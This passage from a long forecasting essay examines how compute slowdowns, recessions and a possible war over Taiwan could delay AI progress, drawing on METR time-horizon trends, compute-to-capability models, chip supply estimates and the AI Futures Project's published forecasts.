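A change of about ten years is far larger than any delay in the slump table, and it shows the danger of calibrating a model on recent spending. Davidson's 2023 inputs did not include the boom, and a modeller who now extrapolates 77% growth could fail to account for its end. Busts could still be important, because the surprise so far has been a boom, and a long depression could cause a much longer delay than three slow years.

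## METR's trend line and a slowdown in compute

Some forecasters extend the trend in what AI systems have achieved so far, rather than projecting spending. They most often use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. This trend has no input for a war or a recession, so anyone who extends it must either add such events separately or argue that the trend already includes them.

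### A line that has become steeper

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models in January, using a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, but the time horizon had recently doubled much faster.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
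|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Some of the speed-up came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR (2026) later corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

The newest values are also the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to test the best systems. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours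 are unreliable with these tasks.

In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the update adds longer tasks, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal relies partly on another news outlet's account.

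The choice of period makes a large difference to forecasts, even before accounting for a war or recession. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI will be able to do a month of software work (167 hours) at the end of 2027 on the recent trend, or at the end of 2029 on the long-run trend.

### Whether the line already includes interruptions

The time horizon kept doubling from 2019 to 2025, despite a pandemic, a worldwide chip shortage and American export controls on advanced chips. If similar setbacks keep happening about as often, they should slow progress about as much as they did before. A forecast that extends the trend line would then already include their effect, and lowering it further for another chip shortage would count that effect twice.

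This is a good argument about common, minor setbacks, but the record supports it less well than it seems to. Only three of the models behind the line (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2023, so a delay of several months during the pandemic might not show up. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, a difference equal to about eight months of progress on the long-run trend. The export controls are also a poor test, because they restricted sales to China and most of the systems at the top of METR's chart come from American companies.

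The line also can't reflect the effects of events that didn't happen in the period METR's data cover. Between 2019 and 2025, no war closed Taiwan's chip factories, no government banned large training runs, and no long depression cut off investment. Seven years without such events are weak evidence that they are rare. If an event has a chance p of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in seven years is (1 − p)^7.

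| Chance of the event each year | Chance of seeing none in seven years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 3% | 81% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 35% | 5% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only yearly chances above about 35%. No serious forecaster thinks a war over Taiwan is that likely. Ruling out a yearly chance of 3% at that level would take 98 years without a war.

Some people therefore point to longer records. The cost of a calculation fell through most of the 20th century, including the Great Depression and the Second World War. This suggests that computing technology can survive terrible events, but it is weaker evidence about AI. The early data points are years apart, so a delay of two or three years might not show. A depression also cuts purchases of computers more directly than it slows progress in making them, and AI companies need enormous numbers of chips. The Second World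 War partly helped computing, since the American army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, but a war that destroyed the leading chip factories would have a very different effect.

Selection bias is also a problem, because people tend to cite the trends that survived. Airliners became faster for decades, but the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and passengers today travel at about the speed they did in the 1960s. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, partly because of regulation.

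Ordinary setbacks still make forecasts uncertain, and forecasters can estimate by how much. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon rises by a fixed average amount each year, plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. If a forecaster estimates the average from m years of data and projects it τ years ahead, then

standard error = σ × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term under the root comes from random variation in future years, and the second from estimating the average with limited data. With six years of data, the error is about 1.1σ one year ahead and 3σ five years ahead. If σ were half a doubling, the five-year error would be about one and a half doublings, or ten months on the long-run trend.

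The data support an allowance like this, but only for the kind of variation they contain. METR fits an exponential curve partly because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. A forecaster therefore can't use these data to estimate the effect of a long slowdown.

AI companies increased their use of compute exponentially over the years that METR's trend line covers. Extending the line assumes that whatever drove progress in those years will continue. If compute was the main cause, the assumption will fail when companies can no longer increase their compute so quickly.

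### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much a slowdown would matter. Their model starts with effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

The growth of the time horizon is then

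growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold yearly growth gives twofold growth.

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find them by running experiments, which use compute E, and that further improvements may get harder to find:

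growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If algorithms improve too fast for the supply of experiments, the rising difficulty slows them down. If they improve too slowly, the growing supply of experiments speeds them up. Their growth therefore settles at

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

With compute growing as fast as it has been, this adjustment takes only months.

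If companies also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total. The two growth equations then combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of total research compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this means ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

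Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and use 0.95 as an estimate of λ ÷ β for OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes 13.6 months to double.

The three-year slump worked out earlier, in which algorithms slow down with compute, follows the same rule.

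### What the test on existing models supports

The model predicts that, when algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute will form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that each include several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

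They then fitted lines with a single slope to 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and test. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the lines predicted, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949.

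The fit is good across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. But the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, which the argument also requires. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, almost half the growth in the time horizon comes from algorithmic progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes an even larger share of overall progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% to 80%.

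The historical trends also don't show how much of the progress compute caused. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates have a constant ratio between those rates, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so a model in which researchers caused most of the progress could fit the same trends and predict a much smaller effect from a compute slowdown.

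Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which algorithms depend on both researchers and experiments. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing at its usual rate, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff has grown fairly slowly. It could be much larger once AI does the work of researchers.

### When compute growth slows

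For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical rate and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

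With this slowdown, AI would be able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

The second delay is longer because 80% reliability is a harder milestone, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028. A milestone that was two years away at that point is now six years away, a delay of four years. One that was three and a half years away is now ten and a half years away, a delay of seven. In general,

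delay = (T − s) × (1 ÷ k − 1)

where T is the original date, s is the date of the slowdown and k is the fraction of the old growth rate that remains. A temporary slump, by contrast, causes about the same delay to every milestone that comes after it.

A compute slowdown makes the choice of milestone more important. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the task lengths estimated from METR's tasks are about 33 times those that AI can handle with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own research. Closing that gap takes about five doublings, which is 2.7 years on the long-run trend but eight years if growth has fallen to a third of that rate. A forecaster who thinks AGI requires AI to handle messy, real work should therefore expect a compute slowdown to delay AGI by more than it delays success on METR's tasks.

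The delay could also be longer if extra compute becomes less useful as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this, and it matched the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. In that version, the slowdown means models can do one-week tasks seven years later than they otherwise would, instead of two.

The forecast already looks too slow for one-week tasks. The long-run trend puts them about two doublings, or 13 months, before one-month tasks, so around 2028. If Faisal's account of METR's update is right, GPT-6 Astra reached that level in 2026. That would be before the projected slowdown in compute, so it wouldn't be evidence against the model's treatment of slowdowns. But it would mean that less progress remains to be made after the slowdown begins.

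The forecast depends just as heavily on OpenAI's plans. The projection used here dates from September 2025, and forecasters such as Halstead have since raised their expectations for AI spending. In the simple example above, each year that companies postpone the slowdown shortens the delay by two years. If growth continued at the old rate until the start of 2029, AI would reach one-month tasks at the end of 2031 instead of 2033. If it continued until 2030, there would be no delay.

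Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and they provide a web tool in which users can enter a different path for compute. The conversion from compute to time horizon follows from stated assumptions, but the scenario's path for compute is one company's plan from a single month, so trying other paths is a better use of the model than quoting 2033.

### Whether the rule has held since 2024

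If the time horizon can grow faster only when compute does, its acceleration since 2024 should have come with faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If the same relationship held for METR's newer figures, research compute would have grown about 17-fold a year since 2024. The trend since 2023 implies growth of about sevenfold a year, or between fivefold and elevenfold within METR's confidence interval.

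Compute probably hasn't grown 17-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimates, described earlier, were about 2.2-fold for OpenAI's total compute and fivefold for training compute at the leading companies. The lower end of the range since 2023 is roughly compatible with the estimate for training compute, but not with the one for OpenAI's total compute.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provides more direct evidence. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

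If that is right, the rule is too strict, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

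METR's finding also covers only training compute, while the rule includes experiments, which Anthropic could have expanded much faster than its training runs. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain. Both explanations would fit the rule fairly well.

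A one-time change in how companies use compute may also explain the recent acceleration. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies can expand this kind of training very quickly while it is a small part of their budget, but not once it is a large part. *METR Time Horizons* therefore projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. METR's tasks are also easy to check this way, so its trend line would show the full effect of such a change. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that growth hasn't slowed yet.

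None of these explanations justifies extending the recent trend indefinitely. If a surge in compute or a shift to reinforcement learning caused it, the trend should slow when the surge or shift ends. If AI's help with research caused it, the trend could continue or accelerate even when growth in compute slows.

In the version of the model that includes researchers, faster growth in research labour could offset a slowdown in compute. For illustration, if AI increased the supply of research labour tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, and growth in research compute halved from a starting rate of fourfold a year, the time horizon would still grow about 12% faster than before either change. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility from their main forecast by assuming that experiments are the only bottleneck. They say the model stops being accurate if a software-only singularity begins,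 meaning that AI improves its own algorithms in an accelerating loop without needing more chips.

The illustration may overstate how much AI labour would help, though, because it assumes that more researchers can make up for missing experiments. A thousand AI researchers waiting to run experiments on the same chips might achieve little more than a hundred. AI researchers also need chips to run on themselves, so a smaller supply of compute would mean fewer of them.

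### A tenth of the compute

This problem is sharpest when chips are lost suddenly. In a 2026 estimate made with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, a company loses 90% of its research compute during takeoff, the period when AI takes over AI research and improves rapidly. The company makes equal cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training, and its compute stays at the lower level. Progress then takes about six times as long (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) as it would if compute had been frozen without a cut.

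The slowdown is less than tenfold partly because research effort doesn't fall as much as compute. Let r be the factor by which research effort falls at a given level of ability, and N the factor by which progress slows. A company with a tenth of the hardware, progressing at 1/N of the speed, must have algorithms that are 10/N times as efficient when it reaches the same level. But those better algorithms are harder to improve further, by a factor of (10/N)^β. Therefore

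N = r × (10 ÷ N)^β

which gives

N = (r × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

If research effort falls fourfold and β is 1, progress slows by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. If improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown is fourfold. If they get harder to find extremely quickly, the slowdown approaches tenfold.

The model needed changing because the usual way of calculating effective compute handles sudden cuts badly. Models such as Davidson's and GATE multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. If a modeller cuts that total by 90%, the AI instantly loses most of its ability, although the company still has the models it trained. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut slows progress by about half or less. The modified model applies new algorithms only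 to later training.

Even so, it treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to start over, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown may be somewhat greater. The timing of the cut matters less. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder milestone, the median slowdown would be about fivefold.

The sixfold estimate and the rule from Whitfill and colleagues describe different situations. If a company lost 90% of its compute and then resumed fourfold annual growth, it would regain its old level in about 1.7 years. Under the rule, its time horizon would end up permanently about 1.7 years behind schedule. If its compute never grew again, growth in its time horizon would gradually fade towards zero under the rule, while in the AI Futures Project's model automated researchers would keep finding improvements, but much more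 slowly. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how soon companies could replace destroyed chips as well as how many they would lose.

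## A war over Taiwan and the supply of AI chips

Forecasters who worry about losing chips usually have a war over Taiwan in mind. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan produces roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in factories owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

Chips already running in American data centres would probably survive a war over Taiwan, but AI companies would lose new deliveries. The expected delay to AI depends on how likely a conflict is, how much chip output it stops, how long replacement takes and how much AI research needs new chips. Many people have estimated the chance of a conflict, but very few have estimated the delay.

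### The chance of a blockade, an invasion or a wider war

China could pressure Taiwan without landing troops. In a quarantine, it would stop selected ships, such as those it suspected of carrying contraband. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade* describes a blockade as halting all shipping and air traffic to and from the island. Chinese forces needed four days to encircle Taiwan in their 2022 exercises, but only 24 hours in 2024. An invasion would put troops ashore, and a wider war would bring in the United States and perhaps Japan.

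Forecasters have been answering Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) for more than four years. According to one forecaster, who quotes the question's rules, an invasion counts only if at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel are in Taiwan, sent to put the main island under Beijing's rule. About 90 people have answered Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), far fewer than have answered the invasion question. Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* shows prices from the betting site Polymarket, where traders bet on a broader event, an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs.

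| Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 20% | July 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2028 | 10% | November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 30% | July 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2035 | 41% | July 2025 |
| Attack on any inhabited territory | End of 2027 | 13% | July 2026 |
| Full-scale blockade | Before 2030 | 40% | November 2025 |
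| Full-scale blockade | Before 2035 | 70% | November 2025 |

The forecast probability for 2028 on the invasion question halved in four months, so the July 2025 figures for 2030 and 2035 are probably out of date too.

The 13% isn't directly comparable with the 10%. Taiwan governs some small inhabited islands close to the Chinese coast, and an attack on one of them would settle the Polymarket bet without any fighting near a chip factory. Trading was also thin, at about $16,400 in a day.

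Adding the blockade and invasion figures together would count some scenarios twice, because an invasion would almost certainly include a blockade. In Orrery's *Will China blockade Taiwan by in 2026?* (2026), the seizure or inspection of a single ship counts as a blockade only if it is part of an enforced pattern that denies access. A loose quarantine might therefore frighten insurers and shipping companies enough to reduce chip exports without counting as a blockade.

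American officials have become less worried about an invasion in the next year or so. In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*. *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) reports their view that an amphibious assault would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

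By October, officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption purge has slowed the Chinese military's preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the danger to grow from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term. The 10% and 13% probabilities both cover periods that end just before the one that worries officials most. A forecaster who converted either into a constant yearly rate would probably put too much of the risk in 2027 and too little in 2028 and 2029.

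An unprepared army doesn't guarantee peace, either. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence institute, notes that Mao Zedong sent light infantry to fight far stronger American forces in Korea only months after the Chinese civil war. In 1962 China fought India just after a terrible famine. In both cases China was responding to an immediate threat to its security, real or perceived. ICDS therefore expects Xi Jinping to hold back in the coming years if Taiwan doesn't declare independence or cross Beijing's other red lines.

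UnHerd reports that superforecasters gave a median estimate of 83% for the chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid after an invasion. If the chance of invasion is 10%, the chance of an invasion followed by American aid is about 8%. The chance of Chinese and American forces fighting each other is presumably somewhat lower, because "aid" could mean weapons rather than troops. A war between China and the United States could also threaten South Korea, whose factories make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

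### What factories outside Taiwan can make

A factory called a fab prints an AI chip's circuits on silicon, and a packaging plant then joins the finished silicon to stacks of memory. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, combines two large processors and eight memory stacks in one package. UDN's *美拚半導體…先進封裝成瓶頸 台積CoWoS技術占了95%市場*, a Taiwanese report relaying The New York Times, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced packaging at about 95%. The United States has about 3% of the world's capacity for chip packaging of all kinds.

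TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that the first fab is now increasing its production of 4-nanometre chips. The second is due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027. But chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and TSMC won't introduce CoWoS, its main process for packaging AI chips, in Arizona until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

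If war broke out in 2027, Arizona's chip plants would help less than their silicon output suggests, because each AI chip also needs advanced packaging. If 10% of the world's advanced chipmaking survived but only 5% of its advanced packaging, deliveries would fall to about 5% of normal.

Other companies could take some of TSMC's work. The packaging company Amkor is building a plant in Arizona that may cost up to $7 billion, and Intel is looking for packaging customers. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) cites reports that about 90% of the packages Intel makes with its rival process work, compared with more than 98% for TSMC's latest. The reported share for Samsung's newest 2-nanometre chips is a little over half. TSMC's customers would also have to redesign their chips for a different fab. Sanders has added that in a boom Samsung's factories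 might already be full of AI chips and have no room for TSMC's orders.

TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027. A plant that could replace 20% of that capacity today could replace only about 6% of it in two years unless it also expanded.

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. Governments at war could skip permits and pay for round-the-clock construction. But every country that wanted a fab would order equipment from the same few suppliers, and many of the engineers who know how to run one live in Taiwan. Three to six years seems a reasonable estimate for replacing the fabs. Packaging plants might be quicker to build, but they couldn't operate without a supply of chips to package.

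### Losing output while the factories still stand

A blockade could stop chip production within weeks without damaging any equipment. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and fabs need constant power as well as foreign chemicals and spare parts. Even if TSMC had stockpiled enough to keep working, it couldn't ship the chips. Production could restart fairly soon after a blockade ended, although it would take time to restore supplies and clear half-finished work.

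Losing the staff would be harder to fix. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* attributes a good part of TSMC's advantage to engineering talent and to knowledge held by a few people. Engineers might flee, join the army or refuse to work for an occupier, and China would probably have great difficulty rebuilding the workforce, according to the essay. Foreign equipment makers could also withdraw the software updates and technicians that keep their machines running.

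Governments could cut off the supply too. An occupying power could forbid exports to the United States, or the US government could ban purchases from an occupied factory. In either case, the chips would still exist, but different companies would get them.

These possibilities matter most in a blockade or a quick surrender. The same essay predicts that in a shooting war, one side or the other would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing.

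### How much compute a war would cost

The effect on compute is easier to estimate if the stock of installed chips is counted separately from the flow of new ones. Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI compute today, the stock normally grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips never wear out. The industry then plans to deliver 1.5 units in the first year.

Now suppose a war cuts deliveries to 20% of that first year's plan, or 0.3 units a year, for three years. The stock grows to 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 units. Without the war it would have grown to 2.5³, or 15.6. The shortfall is a factor of 8.2, which at 2.5-fold a year takes log 8.2 ÷ log 2.5, or about 2.3 years, to make up. In general,

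years of growth lost = n − log(1 + n × f × (G − 1)) ÷ log G

where n is the length of the disruption in years, f is the share of the first year's planned deliveries that still arrives, and G is the normal yearly growth multiple.

| Deliveries, as a share of the first year's plan | Lost after one year | Lost after three years | Lost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
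| 5% | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 0.4 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100% | 0 | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |

If deliveries merely stop growing, as in the last row, the industry loses more than a year of growth in three years, because it had planned to deliver far more each year than the year before.

The length of the disruption matters more than its depth. Cutting deliveries to 5% instead of 20% for three years adds half a year to the delay, but extending the 20% case from three years to five adds 1.7 years. It is therefore more important to estimate how long replacing Taiwan's production would take than the exact share of chips it makes. Assuming that compute normally grows 1.5-fold or fourfold a year, instead of 2.5-fold, would change the 2.3-year delay by less than a month.

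Some of the assumptions are optimistic. If chips wore out at the 30% a year that GATE assumes, the loss would be about 2.8 years instead of 2.3, though owners would probably keep old chips running longer in a shortage. The example also assumes growth returns to 2.5-fold as soon as the three years end. That would require deliveries of 2.85 units in the fourth year, nearly ten times the wartime level. If factories could deliver only the 1.5 units planned before the war, the loss would reach 2.7 years by the end of the fourth year and keep growing.

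AI progress would continue, because a war that cuts deliveries of new chips leaves the existing ones in place. After three years in the main example, the world's compute is only 12% of the planned amount, but 90% more than at the start. Companies could repeat any training run they had done before, attempt somewhat larger ones and keep testing new algorithms. They could also move chips from serving customers to research.

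The AI Futures Project's sixfold slowdown is a poor guide to a Taiwan war because it applies to a company that loses chips it already has. That would happen in such a war only if someone also attacked the data centres or seized the chips.

### From lost chips to a later date for AGI

Sanders' guess that losing TSMC would delay AI by a few years fits the middle of the table, but it was a judgment, not a model's output. The informal essay *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* tries to work out new dates for the AI 2027 scenario by projecting how much compute the scenario's fictional companies would have after an invasion. It assumes that the Chinese company's compute keeps growing exponentially, so the new dates depend heavily on a guess about how well China would cope.

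The stock-and-flow example suggests a delay of roughly 1.1 to 2.3 years. Under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, algorithms slow down along with compute, so losing 2.3 years of compute growth puts AI's time horizon about 2.3 years behind schedule. If algorithms instead kept improving 2.5-fold a year throughout the war, effective compute would normally grow 6.25-fold a year, and making up the 8.2-fold shortfall would take about 1.1 years.

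The true figure could be lower still if researchers who couldn't get chips put more effort into algorithms and found ways to use less compute. They would have a strong incentive to try, but testing the best ideas might still require large experiments.

Both figures are well below the roughly seven-year delay that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seemed to assume in their war factor. Even five years without any deliveries would remove only five years of growth. A seven-year delay would also require something like the destruction of data centres or a long depression.

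How governments share out the remaining chips could matter almost as much as the number of chips. If the leading AI company had a quarter of America's AI compute and the government responded to the war by giving it the rest, its compute would rise fourfold. That is worth about a year and a half of normal growth and would cancel most of the 2.3-year loss. If the government instead kept the chips for military uses, the company could fall much further behind. A war could also start a crash programme of military AI research, and traders in the betting market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* bet on whether that boost would outweigh the loss of chips.

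Chinese companies might lose less than American ones. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that it would be hard to cut off Chinese chip production without bombing the fabs. A war could therefore delay AGI in the United States by more than it delays the world's first AGI, which is all that most timeline questions cover.

Averaged over futures with and without an invasion, the delay is modest. The November 2025 forecast of a 10% chance of invasion before 2028 is equivalent to about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of an invasion before a milestone three years away is 14%. If an invasion caused a 2.3-year delay, the average delay would be about four months, and the median date would move by less than that.

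A blockade might add as much delay or almost none. The Metaculus forecast of 40% before 2030 implies about 12% a year, or a 31% chance within three years. At that chance, a blockade that stopped all deliveries for a year would add nearly four months to the average delay, and one that stopped them for three months would add less than one. Estimating the delay requires a forecast of how long a blockade would last, but the forecasting platforms ask only whether one will happen.

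These averages assume that AI progress doesn't affect the chance of a conflict, but it may. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a true breakthrough in AI, they could look for ways to slow it down. Blockading Taiwan would be an extreme way to do this, and Chinese leaders have many other reasons to act or hold back. But if fast progress makes a conflict even slightly more likely, forecasters who expect AGI soon should use a higher yearly probability of conflict than those who expect it late, although they have fewer years of risk to include.

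## The AI Futures Project

A forecast could include delays like these as separate adjustments, each with its own probability and length. Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has published its forecasters' personal dates next to the dates from its models, so readers can see how much the forecasters changed the results by hand and the reasons they gave.

### April 2025: two models and a caption

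Lifland and Jurkovic used two models to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other estimated when AI would roughly match the best human scores on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for difficulties that those tasks leave out, such as very large codebases and vague instructions. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch used only this benchmark model. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

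| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmark model | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall forecasts allow for geopolitics and macroeconomics, but the caption of the page's main chart excludes catastrophes, slowdowns and supply chain disruptions. If the chart shows the overall forecasts, these exclusions leave little geopolitics to consider, because a war over Taiwan would at least disrupt the supply of chips, and a ban would be a slowdown imposed by government.

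The conflict would disappear if the chart showed the models' results, which don't account for wars. Or perhaps the overall forecasts cover only events that the caption doesn't exclude, such as an ordinary recession or a burst of state spending on AI. But then the shift of two or three years in Lifland's date is hard to explain, because halving the growth of spending for three years delayed AGI by less than a year in the earlier worked example. The most likely explanation is that the group's members hadn't thought much about the question, as the group said in August 2026.

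The overall figures also can't simply be a model's results with a chance of disaster added. Jurkovic's overall range ends in 2040, four years earlier than the range from his benchmark model, and allowing for a war could only have moved the end date later. He was presumably averaging two models and allowing for several doubts at once, but he published only the combined range.

Lifland treated technical difficulties much more carefully. In the benchmark model he added 3 months for complex codebases, 6 months for working without ready-made tests, and 5.5 months for unforeseen difficulties, all measured at the 2024 pace of progress. He gave a range and a reason for each figure, and readers can change any figure they disagree with. The page has no similar list for wars or recessions.

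The group's AI 2027 scenario has a different problem with rare events, which Lifland described in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely development for the next month will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. The scenario's calm stretches are therefore not a prediction that nothing extraordinary will happen. Lifland thought the scenario probably contained too few extraordinary events, although adding one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

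### December 2025: doubts about the model

In December 2025 the group replaced both models with a new one and changed the milestone from the superhuman coder to the slightly easier Automated Coder. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He adjusted these to mid-2032 and 2085.

His main reason was that the model probably had limitations and mistakes he didn't know about. He also thought it might handle data badly, because it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Data could hold progress back more or less than that, and he guessed that modelling it properly would lengthen the forecast a bit. Neither of these reasons was an outside event, though he linked to a longer list of adjustments he had considered.

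The change to the 90th percentile is harder to interpret. A small chance of a lasting ban would lengthen the tail, but so would unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland gave no separate reason for the extra 23 years.

He did adjust in the other direction where he thought the model predicted progress that was too slow. For example, the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, so he raised the chance that superintelligence follows within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and lengthened his forecast.

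In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained that several news articles had made substantial errors about how its forecasts had changed. According to the project, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 by April, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

### August 2026: a different question

The group then switched to technical-feasibility forecasts, which it considers more informative than guesses about possible slowdowns. On this new basis, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

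| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
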